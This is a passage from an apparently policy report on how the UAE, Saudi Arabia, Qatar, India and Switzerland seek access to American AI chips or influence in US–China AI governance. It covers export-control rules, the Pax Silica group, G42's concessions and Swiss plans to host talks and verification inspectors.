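| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but with a promise of favorable review | No | None |
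| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only with individual approval | Only with individual approval | None |

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the rule widens the UAE's access to license exceptions, with conditions attached. Press reports overstated the change by describing military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware as now license-free for the UAE.

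G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The rule doesn't define what would make an Emirati company American. If they stay Emirati, they can use the same application process as any other company. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of a request, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Still, a 270-day permission is a poor basis for financing a 5-gigawatt campus, which takes years to build.

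G42 appears to be taking the condition seriously. Since the rule came out, its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarizes. Another option is to form a new company in the United States. G42 has made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

One sentence is about MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Tahnoon also controls. The Commerce Department "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX backs OpenAI and Anthropic and has raised $49 billion in a fund for AI investments (Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). It still needs licenses, but the sentence signals to officials and MGX's business partners which way the decisions should go.

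### Why the UAE got it

The Commerce Department justifies its rule by citing decades of joint work against Iran and the groups it supports, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own controls on sensitive goods. The department also says the UAE "played a key role" during Operation Epic Fury. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, identifies the operation as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The rule doesn't describe what the UAE did, but the Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* calls it military aid and presents the chips as the reward.

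The bargain also involved money. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, notes in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

The timing suggests that the war mattered more than G42's security measures. G42 had been improving those for more than two years, and chip exports were stalled when the summer began. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Tahnoon went directly to the White House after the war started. The Commerce Department then loosened the rules on chips and on missile and drone technology in a single document. The department put help against Iran at the center of its explanation, though none of this proves that the help was decisive.

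This is an awkward precedent for a state that wants to stay neutral. The UAE could help the United States against Iran without fighting China, so in a narrow sense it did not take sides in the AI rivalry. But a state that gives military support to one party in a war can't claim legal neutrality in that war. A country with Switzerland's commitments could copy all of G42's locks and cameras, but it couldn't offer the military help the UAE offered.

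### The objections

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for about half a billion dollars. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren cites Trump's financial disclosure to say he personally made $263 million in connection with the stake. She wants the commerce secretary to testify (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). Senate Banking Democrats had already counted ten policy decisions after the first deal that benefited the UAE, including an arms sale and the approval of G42's 35,000 chips.

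The same news report correctly notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced the Commerce Department, but a published rule would hardly contain such evidence. TNW adds that no one has made a finding of improper conduct. Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing, arguing that the UAE had received nothing it couldn't otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. He said this before the July rule, and his argument explains the sale of chips in the UAE better than it explains why two particular Emirati companies may buy them without a license.

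Warren's accusation makes the bargain less secure whether or not it is true. A future administration that believes her would have a reason to cancel the bargain even if G42 had followed every instruction.

Security critics worry instead that China could use the chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip exports under Biden, wrote that the UAE would become "a back door for China". Il Foglio explains that Chinese customers could rent the latest chips in Abu Dhabi. McGuire also argued that selling so many chips to the UAE worsens a shortage and slows American AI development.

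The rule only partly protects against this. It requires all end users of license-free chips to be on the approved list. But a customer who rents computing power never receives a chip, and Il Foglio read the rules as not stopping foreign customers from renting. The Commerce Department kept its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users in force, and it has an export control officer in the UAE. Four months later it went further with the November rule on remote access.

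Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has replied to critics that some of the commentary on the rule is inaccurate and that the UAE's new status would make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At a business council event, he emphasized that a trusted control regime has to be "verified", with cybersecurity, physical security and workable ways to comply (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*).

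This reply has some merit. A company that depends on American chips for a multi-gigawatt business would be foolish to risk losing them for a few Chinese customers, and its monitoring could catch smaller abuses. But G42 would run much of that monitoring itself. The Senate Banking Democrats object that a company with G42's history shouldn't help define the standard the US government judges it by. An independent check would answer that objection much better than another promise, and the common operating picture could become such a check if American officials control what it shows them.

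### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has made a similar bet and has gained less from it. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, received permission on the same day as G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Hours earlier, it had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hancock reports two further projects, a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI and a program with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, to install about 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The program is to start in late 2026, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027.

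The July rule covers only the UAE, so it gave Humain nothing. Saudi Arabia has also kept more visible Chinese ties in computing, including a Huawei cloud region that opened in Riyadh in 2023. The UAE may have got better terms because it cut such ties more fully, but the war, the investments and the Emirati leaders' access to the White House are equally good explanations, and two countries are too few to tell which of these mattered.

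Qatar has moved more cautiously. It joined Pax Silica in 2026, as the UAE did, but has no equivalent of the UAE's list of approved chip buyers, so its case helps show how much a country gains from membership alone.

### What Pax Silica adds

Pax Silica, which the State Department runs, began in December 2025, when the United States and a handful of partners, including Singapore, signed a declaration. The Gulf members and India joined in 2026. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) puts the membership at 35 countries, compared with 24 signatories in the Brookings account. The higher figure is probably the number of countries that signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunities at the summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, which Almheiri also gives as 35.

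The commitments are broad. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the summit as an effort to advance trusted AI supply chains and develop secure infrastructure. G42, Core42 and MGX sent people with the Emirati delegation, so the companies that wanted the chips were present when their government discussed the conditions for being trusted.

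The UAE made the most concrete proposal, a shared platform that would show where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. Helberg had already suggested that G42's monitoring system might spread across the group. If other members adopt something similar, what the UAE conceded voluntarily could become a normal condition of membership. Singapore's offer to facilitate American checks also suggests a move in that direction.

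The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, so honoring it gives a member no right to chips. The Commerce Department makes the binding decisions. Its July rule cites the war, the defense partnership and the bilateral AI agreement of May 2025, but not Pax Silica. The State Department, which runs the group, has some influence over who gets hardware because the Secretary of State has a say when Emirati companies apply for approval. Signing may therefore improve a country's reputation with those officials, but it doesn't replace a bilateral deal, as the cases of Qatar and Singapore show.

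### What the UAE gave up, and whether it can go back

G42 made most of the UAE's concessions on China. The company gave up its Huawei equipment, its Chinese investments and the freedom to employ Chinese nationals in its data centers. It accepted audits by an American company and has offered to let the US government see its operations. It may yet give up Emirati control. The state has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its foreign trade minister says the investment is ahead of schedule.

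The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), an account of a trip sponsored by the Emirati embassy, points out that the UAE remains one of China's major trading partners. The July rule attaches no conditions to that trade. CSIS reports that China is pressing hard to strengthen its technological influence in the region, so Chinese companies have evidently not given up on the Gulf. By confining its break with China to one company, the UAE could take a side on advanced chips and keep hedging in the rest of its economy. This arrangement is cleverer than the phrase "all in" suggests, and it is probably the part that other states can most easily imitate.

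Backing out would be much harder for the UAE than for the United States. The Commerce Department issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as the law allows, and it could withdraw the rule in the same way. For G42, the department would not even have to act, because the approval expires by default. Congress could also tighten the terms. Hancock reports that in November 2026, the leader of the Senate Democrats and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China both pushed for new chip controls in the annual defense bill.

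G42 has looked for other suppliers, but the ones Semafor names, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are all American, so they protect it against a shortage at Nvidia but not against US export restrictions. If G42 returned to Huawei, it would get far fewer chips and probably lose access to the American ones. The UAE has some leverage because it could withhold its money and military help from the United States, but doing so would be a considerable risk for a country that Iran has attacked.

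Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would probably win the UAE longer access to chips, but that access would still depend on the US government. Even Microsoft and Amazon can import chips into the UAE without a license only because the Commerce Department has put them on its list, and it can take them off. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership would end the uncertainty because it "converts a licence into a property right." The sale would also leave the UAE hosting an American company where it now has one of its own, and it could not easily buy the company back.

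## The case for relying on size: India

The UAE got its chips by giving up Chinese equipment, accepting American oversight and helping in a war. The argument for India is that it can get American technology with fewer concessions, because its market is too big to shut out and the United States wants it as a counterweight to China.

India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, the Cold War group of states that joined neither bloc. Its governments still value "strategic autonomy", but they now seek it by working with several powers at once, a policy often called multi-alignment. India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS with China and Russia. It doesn't promise to treat the powers equally, and its relations with China have been bad since soldiers on both sides died in a border clash in 2020. India therefore isn't neutral between the two AI rivals, even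 by Singapore's loose standards.

India's size is supposed to keep its options open. A company that has to leave India loses more than a billion potential users and a huge pool of engineers, compared with a good office and about six million local customers in Singapore. It therefore has a strong reason to lobby its own government against a break with India. The Indian government can also attach conditions to entry. If foreign customers leave, data centers in India still have plenty of local demand.

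Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, instead attributes India's influence mainly to its position between the powers. She says the same of Singapore and South Korea, and calls all three "technological swing states", countries with both technical ability and room to maneuver. In her account, they use their influence by delaying commitments, aligning selectively and brokering rules. If she is right, Singapore can do much of what India does. She also thinks non-alignment has become hard to sustain, because every country now depends on the same networks of trade and technology.

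### The summit and the offer to cloud companies

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits and, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026), the first in the Global South. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration. The declaration was voluntary, so endorsing it committed them to little, but India still got both rivals to endorse the same text without being neutral between them.

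Earlier that month, in the February 1 budget, the finance minister had proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers around the world from data centers in India. They would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The budget also offered simplified tax treatment, based on a profit margin of 15 percent of costs, when the data center operator belongs to the same group as the cloud company.

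India offers generous terms to business that could go elsewhere but is stricter about access to its own customers. Any country can offer a tax holiday, but the reseller condition works because companies want India's customers. A small state that imposed the same condition might lose the service. The length of the tax holiday also suggests that India's size alone wasn't enough to attract data centers.

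Three American companies had already made large pledges in late 2025:

- Google said in October that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast.
- Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, its largest investment in Asia.
- Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030, but this covers all its Indian businesses, including retail.

These sums are large, but not in proportion to India's population. Microsoft puts its spending in the UAE, a country of about 11 million people, at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. Cheap energy, state money and a willing government can evidently make up for a small home market, at least for companies that want to build computing capacity.

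Indian companies are building too. Around the time of the summit, Reliance pledged about $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, mostly for data centers and the energy to run them. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) suggests that the November export rule could shift data center business from Southeast Asia to India, and names Reliance, Adani and Tata as the groups working on large projects.

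Public spending on chips is much smaller. The IndiaAI Mission, a program worth about $1.25 billion that began in 2024, mostly subsidizes the rent that startups and researchers pay private providers for chips, rather than buying chips. Users pay less than a dollar per chip per hour. By the summit the program covered about 38,000 chips. The United States let G42 buy nearly as many, 35,000, in a single authorization, and those were a newer and more powerful model.

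The chips are also foreign. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, writes that India's processing power comes from Nvidia and Google hardware, and that a shortage of computing power is still the main constraint on Indian AI. India is stronger in electrical equipment, with companies among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear for large data centers. These companies could earn a lot from the building boom, but foreign customers can replace them much more easily than India can replace Nvidia.

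### Joining Pax Silica

India was not among the seven countries that ITIF (2026) lists as signing the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025. Bhandari recalls worries in India that the country had missed a chance to shape the semiconductor supply chain. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited, and India signed in New Delhi on February 20 during the summit.

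The timing of India's entry into the US-led supply chain pact had a lot to do with trade. In August 2025 the United States responded to India's purchases of Russian oil with an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods, which brought the total on many of them to 50 percent. Trump removed the extra tariff in early February 2026, saying that India had committed to stop the purchases. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the signing two weeks later as another sign that the two countries were resetting ties "after a turbulent year."

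At the ceremony Helberg said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency". He presumably meant dependency on China, but India had just spent six months under American tariffs. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against "any crippling dependence" on the United States, and thinks Washington should assure partners that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted.

In June, India also joined the 35-country Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which endorses a "pro-growth and pro-innovation" approach to regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026).

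### What the San Francisco Declaration commits India to

On November 15, 2026, India signed a second, more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States and eight other Pax Silica members, including Singapore, the UAE and Qatar. A few headlines, such as Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*, made it seem that India was only then joining the group.

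The fullest account is Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories promised to work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies against "undue access, influence or control". Five proposed working groups would put these commitments into practice. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, adds that the partners want a joint list of the technologies and supply chains that need more protection.

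India took on few firm obligations. As Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out, the declaration doesn't name China or ban any supplier, and it gives India no automatic access to controlled technology. It also comes with little money. The State Department has announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress has approved or the department has spent. Even the full amount would be less than 2 percent of what Google alone has pledged in India.

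Even so, the signatories describe themselves as "aligned partners", which is striking wording for India, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicizes the AI supply chain. The commitment could become more serious if the partners agree on a joint list, because India would then face pressure to enforce it against Chinese suppliers that its own companies like for their prices.

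### China, BRICS and Russia

India restricted Chinese technology long before it joined Pax Silica. In April 2020 it began requiring government approval for investment from countries on its land borders. After the border clash that June, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and in 2021 it kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials without formally banning them. Bhandari thinks that India would likewise impose any limits on Chinese companies in its AI supply chain for its own reasons, not at Washington's request.

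So India could give the United States much of what it wanted on Huawei at little extra cost, whereas G42 had to remove working equipment and sell its Chinese investments to reach a similar position.

The restrictions aren't complete, though. Bhandari warns that Indian companies may choose cheap Chinese hardware over the local equipment their government prefers. In January 2025 the technology minister said that India would host open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers, which would let Indians use them without sending data to China.

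India has also stayed in BRICS, which it chairs in 2026, while joining Pax Silica. The UAE, a small country, belongs to both groups too, so the United States evidently doesn't treat BRICS membership as disqualifying.

India's dealings with Russia offer mixed support for relying on size. India bought Russia's S-400 air defense system despite an American law that threatens sanctions for such purchases. The United States sanctioned Turkey over the same system in 2020 but did not sanction India, which is probably the best evidence that India gets special treatment. But the United States had also sanctioned China over the S-400 in 2018, so India's value as a partner against China explains this treatment better than its size does. The 2025 tariff over India's purchases of Russian oil also showed that the United States would penalize India despite its large market.

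### Has size bought better access to chips?

On paper, India has better access than Singapore or the UAE. It has been in Country Group A:5, a list of favored partners, since 2018, while the UAE joined only in July 2026. India is not one of the five countries that the November rule singles out. The rule also restores older license requirements for groups of countries of concern, as Morrison Foerster explains, but India is not in those groups. An Indian company such as Reliance therefore generally doesn't need a license just because the chips are going to India.

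| | India | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Over 1.4 billion | About 11 million | About 6 million |
| Joined Pax Silica | February 2026 | 2026 | December 2025 |
| In Country Group A:5 | Since 2018 | Since July 2026 | No |
| AI chips for local companies | Generally no license | License, except for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | License |
| AI chips for American companies | Generally no license | No license for eight named companies | No license if the exporter reports the sale |
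| License to supply data centers that give Chinese companies significant computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The differences matter most to local companies that want to own their hardware, and less to the big American cloud companies, which can get chips into all three countries. Pax Silica doesn't explain the differences, because India and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on the same day, and the Commerce Department announced the license requirement for Singapore one day later.

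Size doesn't explain them well either. Indonesia has about 285 million people and Brazil more than 210 million, and both are on the list with Singapore, while Estonia and Luxembourg are in A:5 with India. When the Commerce Department moved India into that group, it cited India's defense partnership with the United States and its membership in three of the four international export control regimes, both of which are open to small countries too. Size may start to matter only at India's scale, but China is the only other country that big, so there is no way to test this.

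*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the risk of diversion as the reason for the list. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly notes that the four Southeast Asian countries served as transshipment networks. But in October 2024 Bloomberg News found trade records showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia more than 1,100 high-end Dell servers of a type built for AI, worth about $300 million. India may have avoided the list because those servers went to Russia and not China, or because American officials are more lenient with it. Leniency would support the argument from size, or at least from strategic weight.

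India's advantage isn't secure. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the same middle tier as Singapore and the UAE, with limits on how many advanced chips it could import. The government never enforced that rule, but it showed that American officials were willing to treat a country of 1.4 billion people the same way as much smaller ones. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can add countries to the license list. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a downgrade of their export status, either of which would hurt India a lot.

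India has also accepted tough conditions in trade. Bhandari calls its interim deal with the United States "arguably the most stringent" on rules of origin. These rules decide which country a product counts as coming from, and can stop Chinese goods from entering the American market through India. India agreed that both sides will set such rules, while other partners accepted only that each side had the right to do so.

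Easier licensing hasn't given India more computing power, either. The UAE's preliminary agreement allows for more than ten times as many chips each year as India's public program covers in total. Many Indian buyers run short of money and electricity before licensing limits them.

### What a small state can copy

A small state can copy most of India's methods. It can offer long tax holidays, subsidize computing for its own researchers and run open Chinese models on local servers. It can restrict risky suppliers for its own stated reasons, which looks better to China than doing so on American orders. It can also join a non-binding group late and keep its other memberships, as the UAE has done while staying in BRICS. Most usefully, it can build a good record on export controls, since membership in the control regimes helped India and the diversion of controlled goods hurt Singapore.

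India has so many customers that it can make a foreign company sell through a local partner, and it can expect Google or Microsoft to object if Washington makes business there too difficult. A small state doesn't have that many customers. It could come closest to India's bargaining power by negotiating jointly with its neighbors, but the ASEAN countries, with nearly 700 million people between them, have not yet done this. A small state also can't offer the United States an army on China's border, which has probably done more for India's standing in Washington than its market has.

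## The case for hosting talks and inspectors: Switzerland

A small country without India's advantages might still offer a service that needs few chips. If the United States and China ever negotiate limits on AI, they will need somewhere to meet, and if they reach an agreement, someone will have to check that both comply. The argument for the Swiss model is that a neutral state should provide the place and the staff, and leave the big data centers to others.

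Competing on compute looks unaffordable. Brookings' *Middle-power AI agency* cites an estimate of $286 billion in private American AI investment in 2025, and expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. No coalition of middle powers can match that. Hosting talks costs far less. The Swiss government expects the main event of its 2027 AI summit to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. But both rivals have to want a host at the same time.

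Many people in Swiss AI accept this reasoning. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a consultation report for the Swiss government, draws on a roundtable of 42 people and 52 substantive written submissions. It finds broad agreement that Switzerland's advantage is "trusted convening" and practical governance, not scale. Some contributors thought neutrality mattered less than the credibility of institutions such as the financial regulator.

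Arms control history offers some support for neutral inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organization 47.4 percent of the time, and two-party treaties 4.9 percent. Large groups of governments can't easily organize inspections of one another, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

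But the same data suggest that the United States and China could do without a host if they made a deal alone. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A country that wants to host inspectors therefore has a better chance under an agreement with many members.

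Hiring inspectors may be harder than finding them a building. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many people at AI industry rates would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, which a few rich countries could afford together.

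### Swiss neutrality and the vote of September 2026

Neutrality has been in the Swiss federal constitution since 1848, as a means of keeping the country secure and independent rather than as a goal in itself. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs distinguishes between the law of neutrality, which was codified in The Hague in 1907, and the policy of neutrality, which covers whatever else the government does to make its neutrality predictable and credible.

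The Swiss have been arguing about sanctions, which fall under policy. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government hesitated briefly before adopting the European Union's sanctions under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. Critics led by the right-wing Swiss People's Party argued that the country had moved too close to the EU and NATO, as Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026) recounts.

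Their proposed constitutional amendment would have banned sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be (the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*). On September 27, 2026, 70.15 percent of voters rejected it. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was "not a vote against neutrality".

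The vote settles the question at home for now, but it leaves the government free to decide whether to adopt sanctions in each new war. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, Switzerland could adopt Western sanctions on China and still be legally neutral. Chinese officials would have to consider that before agreeing to base a permanent inspectorate there. The rejected amendment would have given them a firmer promise, but it might have made Switzerland a less appealing partner to American officials.

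### What Geneva has hosted

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. At talks in Bangkok that January, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had arranged the meeting with Chinese officials. A senior American official said beforehand that the purpose was to start communicating about each side's approach, not to cooperate, and that the Americans would repeat their concerns about China's use of AI (Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*). Both governments were willing to meet in Geneva, but they asked very little of their hosts and issued no joint statement afterwards.

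A year later the city hosted the talks that produced a truce in the US–China tariff war. The negotiators held later rounds in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, the first three of which are in NATO countries. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce, Then Copy Its Playbook* (2025) therefore overstates Switzerland's role when it claims that the country made itself "indispensable" by shuttling between the two capitals and providing a neutral venue.

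The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on July 6 and 7, 2026, was much larger. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United States took part only at the working level, and its delegate, an adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth. In a private discussion two weeks later, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, some policy experts found the dialogue abstract and noted that the UN had authorized only one more session.

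Switzerland hosted that meeting and also took a position at it. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries as chair of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights online, and warned of arbitrary surveillance. China isn't a member. A neutral state can hold opinions, but one that hopes to supply inspectors to both sides may have to be more careful about whom it speaks for. The consultation report shows a similar lean, since the partners that contributors named most often included the EU, the G7, Britain, Canada and Japan. One submission argued that Swiss neutrality is credible only if Switzerland also engages China on AI.

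### The 2027 summit, and the missing plan for verification

On June 21 and 22, 2027, Geneva will host the fifth AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, gives two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress for all, and making sure people use it safely and responsibly. The government wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the event, and has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of delivering them. She is a physicist who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN, near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025.

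Switzerland hasn't publicly offered to host inspectors, though officials may be discussing the idea privately. Neither OFCOM's page nor the strategy in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions verification or inspectors. The government's original announcement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), doesn't mention them either. It refers to shaping the debate, promoting Swiss research and highlighting international law.

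Swiss officials describe a more modest role. Schneider (2026), one of the country's main AI diplomats, said in the speech *From New Delhi to Geneva* that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators". He also said that no single institution or instrument could govern AI, comparing it to engines, which are regulated by thousands of separate technical and legal norms. That is sensible for AI as a whole, but checking compliance with a specific US–China agreement would need one body with clear authority.

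The proposals for a Swiss role in verification come from outside the government. One submission to the consultation suggested that Switzerland use its neutrality to run a worldwide service for remote attestation, in which a chip proves to someone far away what software it is running. Others proposed a Swiss AI certificate or trust label. Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026* asks whether the country could become an international verifier that certifies AI systems. Certifying commercial products would be a much easier start than military verification, because companies would volunteer if customers valued the certificate.

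### Public computing and an open model

Switzerland has some technical capacity. The national supercomputing center, CSCS, runs Alps, a public machine that opened in 2024 with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. This is plenty for university research, but less than a third of what the United States let G42 buy in a single authorization. The technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne used Alps to train Apertus, a multilingual language model that they released in 2025 along with its training data and methods.

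Apertus is far from the frontier, but its openness could make it useful for verification. American and Chinese experts could practice on it together without exposing either side's secrets, for example by testing whether they can confirm how its developers trained it. An inspectorate would also need people who know from experience what a large training run looks like, such as the Swiss researchers who built Apertus.

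According to the consultation report, some contributors said that Switzerland lacks production-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. For hosting inspectors, this gap matters more than the number of chips, because an inspectorate that ran tests on a company's unreleased model would need at least that level of security, and probably much more. Switzerland could build a small secure facility, but it would probably run on American chips, as the Alps supercomputer does, and China might then worry about hidden access through the hardware.

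### Why certifiers might gain power

In work on technological swing states such as Singapore and India, Tran offers a theory of why the United States and China might come to need a third country. Tran starts from the fact that nobody can fully interpret a large AI model. A model may contain hundreds of billions of numbers that its developers set through training, and even someone who can see them all may be unable to trace why it gave a particular answer. Tools that try to explain an answer afterwards can contradict one another. Companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep their models secret.

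Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates. Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines, where officials approve a drug based on clinical trials even if nobody fully understands how it works. Authority then moves from the engineers who built the model to whoever runs the checks. If the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI, a third country with credible institutions could check them and gain influence by doing so.

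She describes three ways in which such countries turn their position into influence, with an example of each.

South Korea delays and hedges. It makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips and sent over half of its chip exports to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for its security. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signaling that it might revoke them.

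Singapore uses what Tran calls selective alignment. It works with each power on particular tasks and writes rules that others can adopt, such as its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework. Its strengths are in software, data rules and standards, so it can change partners more easily than a country with many chip factories.

India practices "normative intermediation", or influencing what the rules are about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion of AI from precaution and security toward development and inclusion. Tran writes that later negotiations adopted this language.

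Switzerland isn't one of her cases, but what it plans for 2027 combines Singapore's approach with India's.

The evidence for the theory is weak. Tran acknowledges that her three selected cases are only a first exploration, that she uses network theory as a way of thinking and not as a formal model, and that she doesn't offer a full causal theory. A bigger problem is that neither the United States nor China relies on a third country's certificate to judge the other's AI in any of her cases. The South Korean case is about factories and has little to do with unreadable models.

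Later events have also weakened some of her examples. She counts South Korea's place in the top tier of a January 2025 American export rule as partial protection, but the US government withdrew the rule. Singapore's reputation for careful procedure didn't keep it off the license list in November 2026.

Tran is probably right that certifiers will matter more as models become harder to understand, but they won't necessarily be neutral. Tanner and colleagues report that the US government's testing center has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy invited organizations around the world to pool their tools for evaluating models. Each power may prefer to certify its own companies' models and persuade other countries to accept the results. Some checks, such as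 counting chips, don't require understanding a model.

### Other candidate hosts

Switzerland has plenty of competition, and each of these countries has something to offer:

- Austria is neutral under its own constitution, and Vienna is home to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year.
- The Netherlands hosts the chemical weapons agency in The Hague, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend as the institutional model for an AI inspectorate.
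- South Korea has deep expertise in chips and, with the Netherlands, has led worldwide consultations on military AI (Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*).
- Norway has long experience of mediating in other countries' conflicts, and The Diplomat suggests it as a broker between the United States and China.
- Singapore has working relations with both governments and has already compared its AI testing rules with those of each.
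- The UAE will host the 2028 AI summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), and is building data centers large enough to be worth inspecting.
- Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led and the Chinese-led AI groups.

Most of the other possible hosts are more closely aligned with the United States than Switzerland is. The Netherlands, Norway and South Korea are American allies, while Singapore, the UAE and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica. Austria is in the EU, which joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Shanghai is China's alternative, as the planned headquarters of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but the United States is unlikely to accept inspectors from there. The work could also be split between countries, with diplomats negotiating in Geneva and inspectors working out of Vienna or The Hague, where experienced verification staff already live.

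## How far export rules bind a host country

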